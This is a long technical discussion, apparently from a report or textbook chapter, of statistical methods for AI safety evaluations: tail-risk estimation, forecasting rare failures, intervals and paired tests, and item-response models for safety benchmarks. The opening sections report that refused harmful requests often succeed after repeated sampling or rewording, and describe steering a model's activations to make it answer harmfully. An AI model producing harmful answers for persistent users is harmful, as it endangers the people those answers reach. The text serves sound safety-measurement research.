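A request that a model refuses once may still succeed on a later try. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. When each model gave its single most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B failed on 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it had failed at least once on 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the rate rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The ranking of models can also change. One Llama model failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each gave its most likely answer, but on more after 1,000 sampled answers to each request.

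These counts depend heavily on the judge, since one false alarm per 10,000 harmless answers would mark 63% of requests as failures. They show that two systems with the same score on one answer per request can differ in how they respond to a persistent user, but they don't show that the models are unsafe on most tries.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed. They sample from an unsafe version of the model, whose internal activations they have altered so that it gives harmful answers more often. They weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would have produced it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. The average of the weighted results estimates the original model's failure probability. This gave about the same estimates as direct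 sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most frontier systems.

The results also vary with the wording of a request. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated failure probability was about one in a million, but for the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings it was 19%. A precise estimate for one wording can poorly predict how the system responds when other users word the same question differently.

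Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, propose a way to estimate the probability of rare, severe responses using only a model's answers. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, changes them slightly to find more prompts with responses at least as severe, then repeats with a higher threshold. If each step keeps a tenth, three steps reach the worst 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the shares kept at each step gives the probability. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations, but the tests covered only overlong and repetitive answers, and the prompts came from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues describe the probabilities as reference measures for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

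### Extrapolating from the highest scores

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. For each request, they measure the elicitation probability p, which is the probability that the model responds with the harmful behaviour. Even if a test of 1,000 requests produces no failures, it can still show how p grows among the riskiest requests.

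The method converts each p to a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest. It assumes that the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises, and extends that line to rarer requests. Suppose that one request in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the pattern continues, it will shrink by another third each time requests become ten times rarer, so one request in 10,000 will have a p of at least 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will have a p of at least 1.7%.

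Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Some were so far off that the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key piece of information, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude.

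The forecast depends on two assumptions stated in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026). The line has to stay straight all the way to the rarest requests in deployment, and the test has to include the kinds of request that carry the highest risk. A line fitted to ordinary requests contains no information about a rare kind of attack that the test lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast how likely eleven open models were to begin a response with an offensive word, using real prompts labeled toxic in a public dataset. All eleven forecasts were too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast.

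That test is harsh because it fits the line to only 44 prompts and uses the worst size for each model. In other simulations with 5,000 prompts, the forecasts for four of five risk scores were too high on average. But a developer can't tell beforehand whether a forecast will be too high or too low, and the errors are far larger than most differences between systems that people want to compare.

Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to predict which of two attack-writing models would find the riskiest request on a fixed budget. The forecasts picked the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Extrapolation may help a developer notice that one system is far riskier than another, but there is no evidence that it can separate two systems whose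 rates of rare failure differ by a factor of two.

### Which mistake costs more

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to replace A with B. If the developer calls B equal when it is worse, users receive more harmful answers until somebody notices. If the developer calls B worse when it is equal, it delays the release, pays for unnecessary safety work, and leaves users with an older system that may be less useful. For a fixed number of items, making one mistake less likely makes the other more likely. The table shows this for 150 requests given to both systems, with the same proportion of discordant items as in the example.

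| Treat B as worse if its failure rate is higher by more than | Chance of calling an equal B worse | Chance of missing a true 4-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 points (the 5% convention) | 2.5% | 63% |
| 4.1 points | 5% | 51% |
| 3.2 points | 10% | 37% |
| 2.1 points | 20% | 22% |
| 0 points | 50% | 5% |

The conventional 5% covers errors in both directions, so the chance of wrongly calling B worse is 2.5%. The convention does not limit the values in the last column.

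Suppose that, before the test, the developer considers true gaps of zero and 4 points equally likely and ignores all other values. The 4.9-point threshold then minimizes expected harm only if a false alarm is about six times as harmful as a miss. If the two are equally harmful, the best threshold is 2 points, and the observed gap of 4 points would be enough to treat B as worse. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should treat the two systems as equal only if B beats A by at least about 1.5 points in the test.

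There are still good arguments for the convention. A fixed 5% threshold is harder to manipulate than one based on prior odds and the harm from each kind of error, because those are open to dispute and a developer that wants to release B could choose values that favour it. The fixed threshold also keeps false alarms manageable when there are many comparisons. Williams and colleagues track 20 categories of misbehaviour. If nothing had changed between two releases, the conventional threshold would produce an average of one false alarm every two releases, while a 20% chance of a false alarm in each category would produce four per release.

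In a release decision, the usual test's 5% limit controls the less harmful mistake, which is finding a difference where none exists. Kaplan notes that someone who considers it worse to pass an unsafe model should choose a higher power, which requires more questions. Raising the power from 80% to 95% takes about two-thirds more. A non-inferiority test addresses the problem more directly, because its error rate is the chance of passing a system that is worse by the full margin. A developer who runs too small a test then fails to clear the system, and so has a reason to run a larger one. For severe harms, even a 2.5% error rate may be too high, and lowering it to 0.5% takes about 50% more questions.

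Non-inferiority is also harder to show when there are many categories. With 80% power in each of 20 independent categories, a new system that was exactly as safe as the old one would pass all 20 only about 1% of the time. An 80% chance of passing them all requires 99% power in each, which takes about 2.3 times as many items. A developer can reduce that number by deciding in advance which categories are serious enough to block a release.

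## Simulation studies of short tests: which intervals and tests keep their promise

The usual confidence intervals and significance tests rely on a normal approximation that is doubtful with only nine failures, so their error rates on short evaluations may be higher than stated. Researchers can check this by simulation. They choose a true failure rate, simulate thousands of evaluations with that rate, calculate an interval for each, and count how many intervals contain the true rate.

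### Five simulated settings

Bowyer and colleagues ran such simulations using success rates (100% minus the failure rate). In the simplest experiment, they drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 tests. They compared the usual formula with two main alternatives. The bootstrap resamples the test's items 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting scores. The Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely.

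With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. It did worse on shorter tests, and the bootstrap interval also covered the true rate too rarely. The Bayesian interval and the Wilson interval, an older method for proportions, were both close to their stated coverage at every test size. The other four settings gave similar results.

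| Setting | Coverage of the usual methods | Recommended by Bowyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One system, independent items | 92.5% with 100 items, lower with fewer | Wilson or Bayesian interval |
| One system, items in clusters | Too low, even with clustered standard errors | Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster |
| Two systems, different items | Far too low on short tests | Bayesian interval for the difference or the odds ratio |
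| Two systems, same items | Far too low on short tests | Bayesian model that includes the correlation between the systems |
| F1 score | Too low with the bootstrap | Bayesian model of the four possible outcomes |

The F1 score matters for filters and automated judges. It combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are failures, with recall, the share of real failures that the filter flags. It isn't a plain average, so the usual formula doesn't apply directly.

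Bowyer and colleagues' simulation is good evidence against the plain clustered formula on short tests. They write that they know of no readily available non-Bayesian method for clustered data, but they didn't try the t-distribution multiplier or the wild cluster bootstrap, so the simulation leaves open whether a Bayesian model beats those corrections.

### Failure rates near zero

An average over all success rates hides the worst cases, which occur near 0 and 100%. Few of the simulated rates are that extreme, although many safety scores are. Suppose a system's true failure rate is 1% and the test has 100 items. The system passes every item with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and the usual interval then has zero width and misses the true rate. With one to five failures, the interval does contain 1%, and more than five failures almost never occur. This "95%" interval therefore contains the true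 rate about 63% of the time.

With a true failure rate of 2% and 150 items, coverage is about 80%, because the interval misses the true rate whenever a test has no failures or only one (with one failure, it ends at 1.97%). At 6%, which is A's observed rate, coverage rises to 94%. The whole interval lies below the true rate in 5.0% of tests and above it in 0.9%, so when the usual formula misses, it tends to make a fairly safe system look safer than it is.

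In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated tests of up to 100 items with 12 fixed pass rates from 2% to 98%. The usual interval contained the true pass rate 69% of the time with 15 items, 88% with 50 and 91% with 100. For the worst combination of pass rate and test size, it contained the true rate 17% of the time.

### Three better intervals for one system

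The usual formula calculates the standard error from the observed failure rate, which is why it breaks down when there are no failures. The Wilson interval calculates it from each candidate for the true rate instead. It contains every rate p for which the observed rate, p̂, is at most 1.96 standard errors away:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / n.

Solving this for A's 9 failures in 150 gives an interval from 3.2 to 11.0%. If the true rate were 11.0%, the standard error would be 2.56 points, and A's 6% would be 1.96 standard errors below the true rate.

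The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of the normal distribution. For A, the lower limit is 2.8%, the true failure rate at which nine or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is 11.1%, the rate at which nine or fewer would have that probability. The method guarantees at least 95% coverage when items are independent. Because failures come in whole numbers, coverage is usually above 95% and the intervals are wider than necessary.

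The Bayesian interval for a proportion comes from the beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Starting from a uniform prior, the updated distribution is

Beta(1 + failures, 1 + passes),

which for A is Beta(10, 142). The middle 95% of it runs from 3.2 to 11.0%, the same as the Wilson interval to one decimal place.

| Method | 9 failures in 150 | No failures in 150 | Coverage at a true rate of 1%, 100 items |
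|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 2.2 to 9.8% | 0 to 0% | 63% |
| Wilson | 3.2 to 11.0% | 0 to 2.5% | 92% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 2.8 to 11.1% | 0 to 2.4% | 98% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 3.2 to 11.0% | 0.02 to 2.4% | 92% |

In the last column, the Wilson and beta intervals also cover the true rate slightly less than 95% of the time. They miss it when three or more items fail, because their lower ends are then just above 1%. These misses overstate the failure rate, which is usually less harmful in a safety test than understating it.

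Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson and Bayesian intervals because they consider Clopper-Pearson too wide. Arawjo also recommends Wilson, whose average coverage stayed between 94.6 and 96.0% at the test sizes reported and never fell below 90.8% for any combination of rate and size. Clopper-Pearson's coverage never fell below 95.0%, and its intervals were only about 10% wider on average. For a claim that a failure rate lies below some safety limit, guaranteed coverage seems worth the extra width.

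### Tests for two systems

Fisher's exact test is the classic small-sample method for comparing two systems that answer different items. It takes the total number of failures as given and calculates the probability, p, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the systems were equally safe. If A and B had answered different requests, their 24 failures, split 9 to 15, would give p = 0.29.

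An interval based on Fisher's test applies to the odds ratio, the odds of failure for one system divided by the odds for the other (1.74 for B against A). Its coverage is guaranteed, but in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues it was infinitely wide, and therefore useless, in 43.5% of tests with three items, 6.5% of those with 30, and 1.9% of those with 100.

A and B answered the same requests, so McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant items, is the right choice. The coin-toss calculation that gave p = 0.18 was the exact version of this test. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split. A 10-to-4 split in either direction has a probability of 12%, so the mid-p value is 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.12. The large-sample version divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum, (10 − 4)² / 14 = 2.57, which gives p = 0.11.

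The exact version is more cautious than its nominal 5% error rate. With 14 discordant items, it requires a split of at least 12 to 2, which would occur only 1.3% of the time if each item were equally likely to favor either system. The mid-p version also counts an 11 to 3 split as significant, which raises the false positive rate to 5.7%, slightly over the limit. If the discordant items in the example had split 11 to 3, the exact p would be 0.057 and the mid-p 0.035, so the choice of version would determine whether the difference was significant. Evaluators should therefore choose the version before they see the results.

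The exact test can't reach p < 0.05 with fewer than six discordant items, because even a 5 to 0 split gives p = 0.06. The mid-p version needs at least five. Two systems that each fail three of 150 requests have at most six discordant items, so a comparison of two fairly safe systems may have no chance of a significant result.

The large-sample and exact versions can disagree on long tests too. Kotawala compared two open models, gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 10,042 questions. The gap was 0.46 points, with p = 0.049 by the large-sample test and 0.054 by the exact one. These values represent practically the same evidence, but they fall on opposite sides of the 5% threshold.

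Arawjo recommends the mid-p version together with the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one imaginary item to each of the two discordant counts before calculating the gap. For A and B, the counts become 11 and 5 out of 152, and the interval runs from −1.2 to 9.1 points. The usual paired formula gives −0.9 to 8.9. If there were no discordant items, the Bonett-Price interval would still run from −1.8 to 1.8 points.

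In Arawjo's simulations of paired pass-or-fail tests, the lowest coverage of the Bonett-Price interval was 91.7%, against 89.0% for the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. Arawjo takes this as a reason to prefer Bonett-Price, but each figure comes from only 300 simulated tests, so the 2.7-point gap could be due to chance. The Bonett-Price interval also produced fewer false alarms (1.2% against 2.3%), but both rates are well below 5%. The Bayesian method detected more of the true differences (24% against 20%), which counts in its favour for a safety comparison.

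Arawjo also reports that the paired Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items, probably because of how the published code computes it. The code draws 10,000 sets of parameter values from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the data, and fewer of them fit well as the test gets larger. More draws would probably fix this, but anyone who runs the code unchanged on 150 requests should check the result.

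The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of systems. Five systems make ten pairs, and ten independent 95% intervals would all be right only 60% of the time. The Šidák correction raises the level of each interval to 0.95^(1/10), or 99.5%, which increases the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.80. With this correction, all the intervals in Arawjo's simulations were right at least 95% of the time on average, and just under 90% of the time in the worst case. For p-values, Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf resampling method for tests with at least 30 items. This method can produce too many false alarms when results are very lopsided, so if any system has fewer than five failures, as many do in safety tests, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, which adjusts the ordinary McNemar p-values.

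### Whether the simulations favour the Bayesian method

In their main experiments, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true success rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian interval uses as its prior. When the two match, a correctly calculated 95% credible interval must contain the truth exactly 95% of the time on average, so its good coverage shows little more than that the code works. The poor coverage of the usual formula is a real finding, because nothing in the set-up guaranteed it.

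Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge this and repeated the experiments with true success rates drawn from narrow ranges around 50, 83 or 17%, while keeping the uniform prior for the analysis. On very short tests, the Bayesian intervals for a single system were too wide because the prior still gave weight to extreme rates that never occurred, but this problem shrank quickly as the tests got longer. Fixing the true rate at 50, 80 or 95% gave similar results. In general, Bayesian coverage was no worse than that of the usual formula, and often better. In the paired setting, the two methods had very similar coverage when the systems were equally good, and the Bayesian method was more robust when they differed.

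These checks answer the objection for failure rates of 5% and above, but they included no lower fixed rates. Arawjo's simulations go down to 2%, where the coverage of the uniform-prior interval for one system fell as low as 81%. For example, with ten items and a true failure rate of 2%, a single failure gives an interval that starts at 2.3%. The interval therefore misses the true rate whenever any item fails, which happens 18% of the time.

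For very rare failures, how the interval is chosen also matters. The middle 95% of a beta distribution never includes zero. With no failures in 100 items, it starts at 0.025%, so if the true rate is one in 10,000, every possible result gives an interval that excludes it. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting only an upper limit, or by using the highest-density interval, which contains the most plausible values and starts at zero when there are no failures. The upper end, which matters most for safety, is sound in either case.

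### When the usual formula is good enough

Bowyer and colleagues don't dispute that the usual formula normally suffices when its assumptions hold. But they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large tests, and that nobody can say in advance how many items the formula needs. They deliberately avoid naming a number.

Besides inventing data, Arawjo drew short tests at random from real benchmark results and checked whether the intervals contained the full-benchmark scores. The usual interval did so 85% of the time with 15 items and 95% of the time with 100. With 100 items, the bootstrap for paired results had 96% coverage on the real data, against 89% on the invented data, which included deliberately lopsided cases. So the usual formula is often adequate with 100 items and scores in the middle of the range. But most of these benchmarks measure capability, and average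 coverage across them is weak evidence of how well the formula works for a system that fails on 1% of items.

The dispute over which formula to use hardly matters for the comparison between A and B. The paired p-values range from 0.11 to 0.18, and the intervals differ by a few tenths of a point. More requests would change the conclusion.

Only the Bayesian approach gives a probability that one system is safer than the other. With uniform priors on A's and B's separate failure rates, the probability that B is less safe is about 89%. A paired calculation with a flat prior over the four cells of the table raises it to 94%. A reader may find this more useful than p = 0.18, but it depends on a prior under which exact equality has zero probability and large gaps are as plausible as small ones. If B is a minor update of A, a small gap is more plausible beforehand, and the probability that B is less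 safe should be lower.

### Intervals for repeated answers

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, apply Bayesian intervals to tests in which a model answers each question several times. They want to replace pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers succeeds, which researchers often use to rank models on small mathematics tests. Their method gives each question its own success probability with a uniform prior. After s successes in N answers, the estimate for that question is

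(s + 1) / (N + 2),

and the score is the average of these estimates. The standard deviation has an exact formula too. The method also handles graded outcomes, such as refusal, partial help and full help, if the evaluator assigns each a weight.

This method treats the questions as fixed, so its interval supports claims only about scores on those questions. With a uniform prior, it ranks models in the same order as their average scores, so it adds only an interval to the average.

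Hariri and colleagues ran 11 models on four mathematics competitions, with 80 answers to each question. On two of the competitions, the ranking from their method settled after an average of 44 and 27 answers per question, compared with about 70 and 49 for the best version of pass@k. But they counted a ranking as settled when it matched the order of the average scores after all 80 answers, which favours a method that ranks by average. Pass@k instead measures the chance of at least one success in k tries. In a safety test, that is the chance that a persistent user gets a harmful answer within k tries, which a developer may need to know even if it takes more answers to estimate.

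A simulation in the same paper shows that small differences take many answers to confirm. Two artificial models had true scores of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. With 80 answers per question, the better model scored higher 84% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence in the order took about 199 answers per question, or nearly 6,000 per model, and the conclusion would still apply only to those 30 questions. The paper also advises against declaring a winner while the two models' intervals overlap. That rule is much stricter than testing the difference directly, which is how the figure of 199 was calculated, and would require roughly 570 answers per question.

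The uniform prior on every question seriously inflates low failure rates because it has the same effect as adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass to each question. If A answered the 150 requests once, the prior would add 150 imaginary failures to the nine real ones. A's estimated failure rate would be 35%, with an interval from about 32 to 39%, although its observed rate was 6%. B's estimate would be 37%, so the two systems would be in the right order, but both rates would be far too high. With 80 answers per request and the same 6% failure rate, A's estimate would be 7.1%. The beta interval for a whole test avoids this problem because it adds only two imaginary answers in total.

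The method lets evaluators replace the uniform prior with results from an earlier version of the model. In simulations with eight artificial models, Hariri and colleagues found that this improved the ranking when there were few new answers. But when they used as many as 16 earlier answers per question, the old results began to hurt the ranking as new answers came in. They leave the choice of how much earlier data to use to future work. In a safety test, a prior from an older model that refused reliably would make a new model's lapses look rarer than they are until enough new answers outweighed it.

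## Reanalyses that put many different systems on one scale

A and B were easy to compare because both systems answered the same 150 requests. Published comparisons are often messier. A table may cover 20 systems, some of them tested on only half the items because they came out later or cost too much to run, and the items may fall into a dozen hazard categories with only a few in each. Statisticians handle such data by fitting one model to all the results, which jointly estimates how safe each system is and how hard each item is.

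### System ability and item difficulty

Suppose that a third system, C, answered only the 50 hardest requests and failed on 6 of them (12%). If 8 of A's 9 failures were among those 50 requests, A failed on 16% of them and C did better, even though A's failure rate on all 150 requests (6%) is half of C's. With two systems, it's enough to compare results on the items that both answered. With 20 systems, each missing different results, there may be few items that all of them answered, but a logistic model can use all the partial overlaps.

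The model gives each system an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b. The log-odds of a safe response (the natural logarithm of the chance of a safe response divided by the chance of a failure) are

log-odds = θ − b, or equivalently P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

Only the difference between θ and b matters, so analysts usually fix the average difficulty at zero. A system that fails on 6% of requests of zero difficulty has an ability of 2.75, and one that fails on 10% has an ability of 2.20. The difference in ability, 0.55, is the same for every item, but the gap in percentage points depends on the item's difficulty. On a request of difficulty 1, the two systems would fail 15% and 23% of the time, and on a request of difficulty −1, about 2% and 4%. A gap of 4 points on an easy test can therefore reflect a larger difference in ability than a gap of 4 points on a hard one.

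Missing results bias the estimates if they are missing because of how the system behaved. If testers dropped every request on which C crashed or ran out of time, the model would treat those requests as if C had never received them.

Psychologists developed this approach, called item response theory or IRT, for human exams. The most common version adds a discrimination, a, for each item:

log-odds = a(θ − b).

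An item's discrimination, a, measures how sharply it separates safer systems from less safe ones. The information an item provides about a system's ability is a²P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a safe response. If two requests have the same discrimination, one that a system fails half the time is therefore about 25 times as informative as one it fails 1% of the time.

When systems answer the same items, their estimated abilities depend on the total discrimination of the items they pass. Two systems with the same accuracy can therefore get different ability estimates, as *Position* (2025) points out. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ability rankings differ more from accuracy rankings on benchmarks where discrimination varies more. This weighting can be hard to defend in a safety test. If failures on a request about nerve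 agents are unrelated to failures on other requests, that item has low discrimination and hardly affects a system's estimated ability, even though a developer may care about it most.

### Results that come in groups

When items fall into hazard categories, analysts can add a term for each system in each category:

log-odds = θ − b + v,

where v is how far the system's ability in that category departs from its overall ability. The model treats the values of v as draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and estimates its standard deviation from the data. If categories hardly differ, the standard deviation is small, and the model pulls each category's estimate most of the way to the system's overall level. If they differ a lot, it leaves the estimates mostly alone. This is partial pooling.

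A beta prior gives a version that is easy to calculate by hand. Suppose a system fails on 3 of 12 items in one category, and the results in other categories justify a prior worth 50 items with a 6% failure rate. The prior adds 3 imaginary failures in 50 imaginary items, so the estimate is

(3 + 3) / (12 + 50) = 9.7%,

instead of 25%. The 95% credible interval runs from 3.7 to 18.1%, while the Wilson interval from the 12 items alone runs from 8.9 to 53.2%. With 30 failures in 120 items, the same prior would lower the estimate only to 19.4%. Pooling can also change which category looks worst. A category with 10 failures in 60 items has a lower observed rate (17%) than the one with 3 in 12, but a higher pooled estimate (11.8%).

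Giving the prior a weight of 50 items implies that true failure rates vary between categories with a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. If the standard deviation were 8 points, the prior would be worth only about 8 items, and the estimate would be 17.5%. A dozen small categories allow only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

Pooling also assumes that nobody had a reason to expect this category to be different. If the developer had just removed a filter for cyberattack requests, results on self-harm would be of little use for estimating the new failure rate on cyberattacks. If the true failure rate in the category is 25%, a test of 12 items with this prior will give an estimate of 9.7% on average. A safety report that uses pooled rates should therefore print the raw counts beside them.

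### Reanalyses by NIST and the UK AI Security Institute

Keller and colleagues fitted a generalized linear mixed model, a logistic model with terms that vary by item, to results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a knowledge test in several languages). They compared the method with a simple average and with a "regression-free" method that averages several trials per item.

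On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods gave similar scores but different intervals. For the fixed-set score, the simple average produced much wider intervals than the regression-free method because it included item noise. For the population score, the simple average had the widest intervals, followed by the regression-free method and then the mixed model. NIST notes that the mixed model needs more assumptions, so its narrower intervals are an advantage only if those assumptions are roughly right. NIST also gives evaluators some ways to check them.

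The mixed model can also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and one about spotting invalid arguments. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently, but their performance varied more from question to question. Precision would therefore improve more from extra tries on the argument task and from new questions on the table task. The same analysis found only a weak relationship between how hard GPQA-Diamond's question writers thought a question was and how hard the models found it. Safety testers who balance a test by experts' guesses at difficulty may therefore not be balancing it for the systems.

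*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the UK AI Security Institute's software for fitting Bayesian models with several levels, such as domains and the benchmarks within them. In its first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. Averaging over all the items gives about 78%, mainly because there were more than five times as many reasoning items. The hierarchical model estimates an overall score of about two-thirds, midway between the two domain scores. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the two domain scores would give much the same result, but they consider the standard error of such an average unreliable.

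The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 items. Ordinary t-tests and the hierarchical model both showed that GPT-4o was better on DS-1000, a coding test, and BoolQ, a yes-or-no question test. On DS-1000, the hierarchical model's intervals were 34 to 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 47 to 53% for GPT-4o. Pooling made little difference with this much data. Pairing the two models' results item by item, which neither analysis did, would probably have improved precision more than pooling.

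In the third example, four models attempted the 165 agent tasks in GAIA about ten times each in every setting. On most tasks, a model either passed every time or failed every time. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted these results better than an ordinary binomial model. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at all three levels of difficulty. It helped o1 on easy and medium tasks but not on hard ones.

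The default settings in these examples could be risky on a short safety test. In the first two, the prior on the standard deviation between domains favours values of about 0.1 or less on the log-odds scale. Luettgau and colleagues describe their priors as mildly informative, and these priors do little harm with thousands of items. But at a failure rate of 6%, a standard deviation of 0.1 gives the prior the weight of about 1,800 items, so 3 failures in 12 would produce an estimate of 6.1%. The 50-item prior corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6. An evaluator who copies the code for a test with 12 items per category should set a wider prior and check how much the results change.

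Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two systems as equivalent if one system's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule makes equivalence easier to claim when a test is small, because small tests give wide intervals. For example, a system that failed one of only 10 requests has a 95% credible interval from about 1 to 37%. A's interval lies well inside that range, so the two systems would count as equivalent. The equivalence tests with a margin fixed in advance avoid this problem.

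*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 ICML paper, compares four methods: ordinary confidence intervals, a bootstrap that resamples items, a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters, and hierarchical Bayesian models. The first two ignore how the results are grouped, and the paper reports that such methods gave biased estimates and could show false differences between models. The cluster bootstrap accounts for the grouping, but its estimates still changed substantially with the amount of data. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

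Stability is useful but doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model with a very strong prior would give nearly the same answer for any amount of data, even if that answer was wrong. Simulations with known failure rates would be more convincing evidence, especially if one category is much worse than the rest.

Analyses of agent tests may need more levels than question and category. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) divides results into scenarios, instances of each scenario, and repeated samples of each instance. It calculates uncertainty at each level, so evaluators can see whether an agent is inconsistent on the same task or just better at some tasks than others.

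### Shortened and adaptive tests

Once analysts know the difficulty and discrimination of each item, they can drop the items that provide little information. tinyBenchmarks, published in 2024, fitted an IRT model to public leaderboards and used a small set of items to estimate the full scores. It and a similar project, metabench, needed only 1 to 3% of the items. In 2025, Fluid Benchmarking combined IRT with adaptive testing, which works as follows:

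1. Start with an average guess at the system's ability.
2. Choose the unused item with the most information at that ability.
3. Record the response and update the estimate.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied this method to six safety benchmarks. They held out ten models, estimated the item parameters from the rest, and checked whether a short test ranked the ten in the same order as the full benchmark. They averaged the results over 70 to 100 random splits and aimed for a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order.

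| Benchmark | Items in full test | Adaptive items needed | Rank correlation with as many random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | 0.97 |

Using six items instead of 5,694 is a large reduction. But random items did as well as adaptive ones on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench, where random items reached 0.90 with about 556 items.

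A rank correlation of 0.90 is also a weak standard for small differences. If a short test swapped the first and second of the ten models, the third and fourth, and so on down the ranking, the correlation would still be 0.94. A short test can therefore reliably separate models that are far apart and still order two close ones no better than chance.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of up to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks containing 5,255 items. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptive items estimated the full score with 18 to 34% less error than ten random items. With 25 items, the reduction was 4 to 21%. With 50, random items did as well as adaptive ones or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

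Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say the ten-item tests cut costs by 97 to 99%, but most of that saving comes from accepting a less precise score. If error falls with the square root of the number of items, ten adaptive items with 18 to 34% less error are worth about 15 to 23 randomly chosen ones. Adaptive selection therefore reduces the number of items needed for the same precision by roughly a third to a bit more than half.

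The remaining errors are too large to detect a gap like the one between A and B. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a fixed 25-item test to estimate scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The typical error was 5.2 points, compared with 6.5 for random items. Such a test could be useful for checking each version of a model during training for large changes, but not for deciding whether a system fails on 6% or 10% of requests.

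Adaptive tests also give different items to different systems, so evaluators lose much of the benefit of pairing and must rely on the estimated item difficulties. Fixed short tests keep the comparison paired, and Spagliardi and colleagues recommend them when comparability matters most. They also consider IRT most useful for benchmarks that evaluators will run on many models, since estimating the item parameters may take more work than it saves on a single evaluation.

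Another claimed advantage of IRT is that it can separate models whose scores are all close to 100%. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread comes from the log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 100%. For example, a system that fails one item in 1,000 differs by 0.7 in log-odds from a system that fails two, although the extra failure could easily be due to chance. The estimated abilities therefore need uncertainty intervals, just as the scores do.

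### When a common scale is misleading

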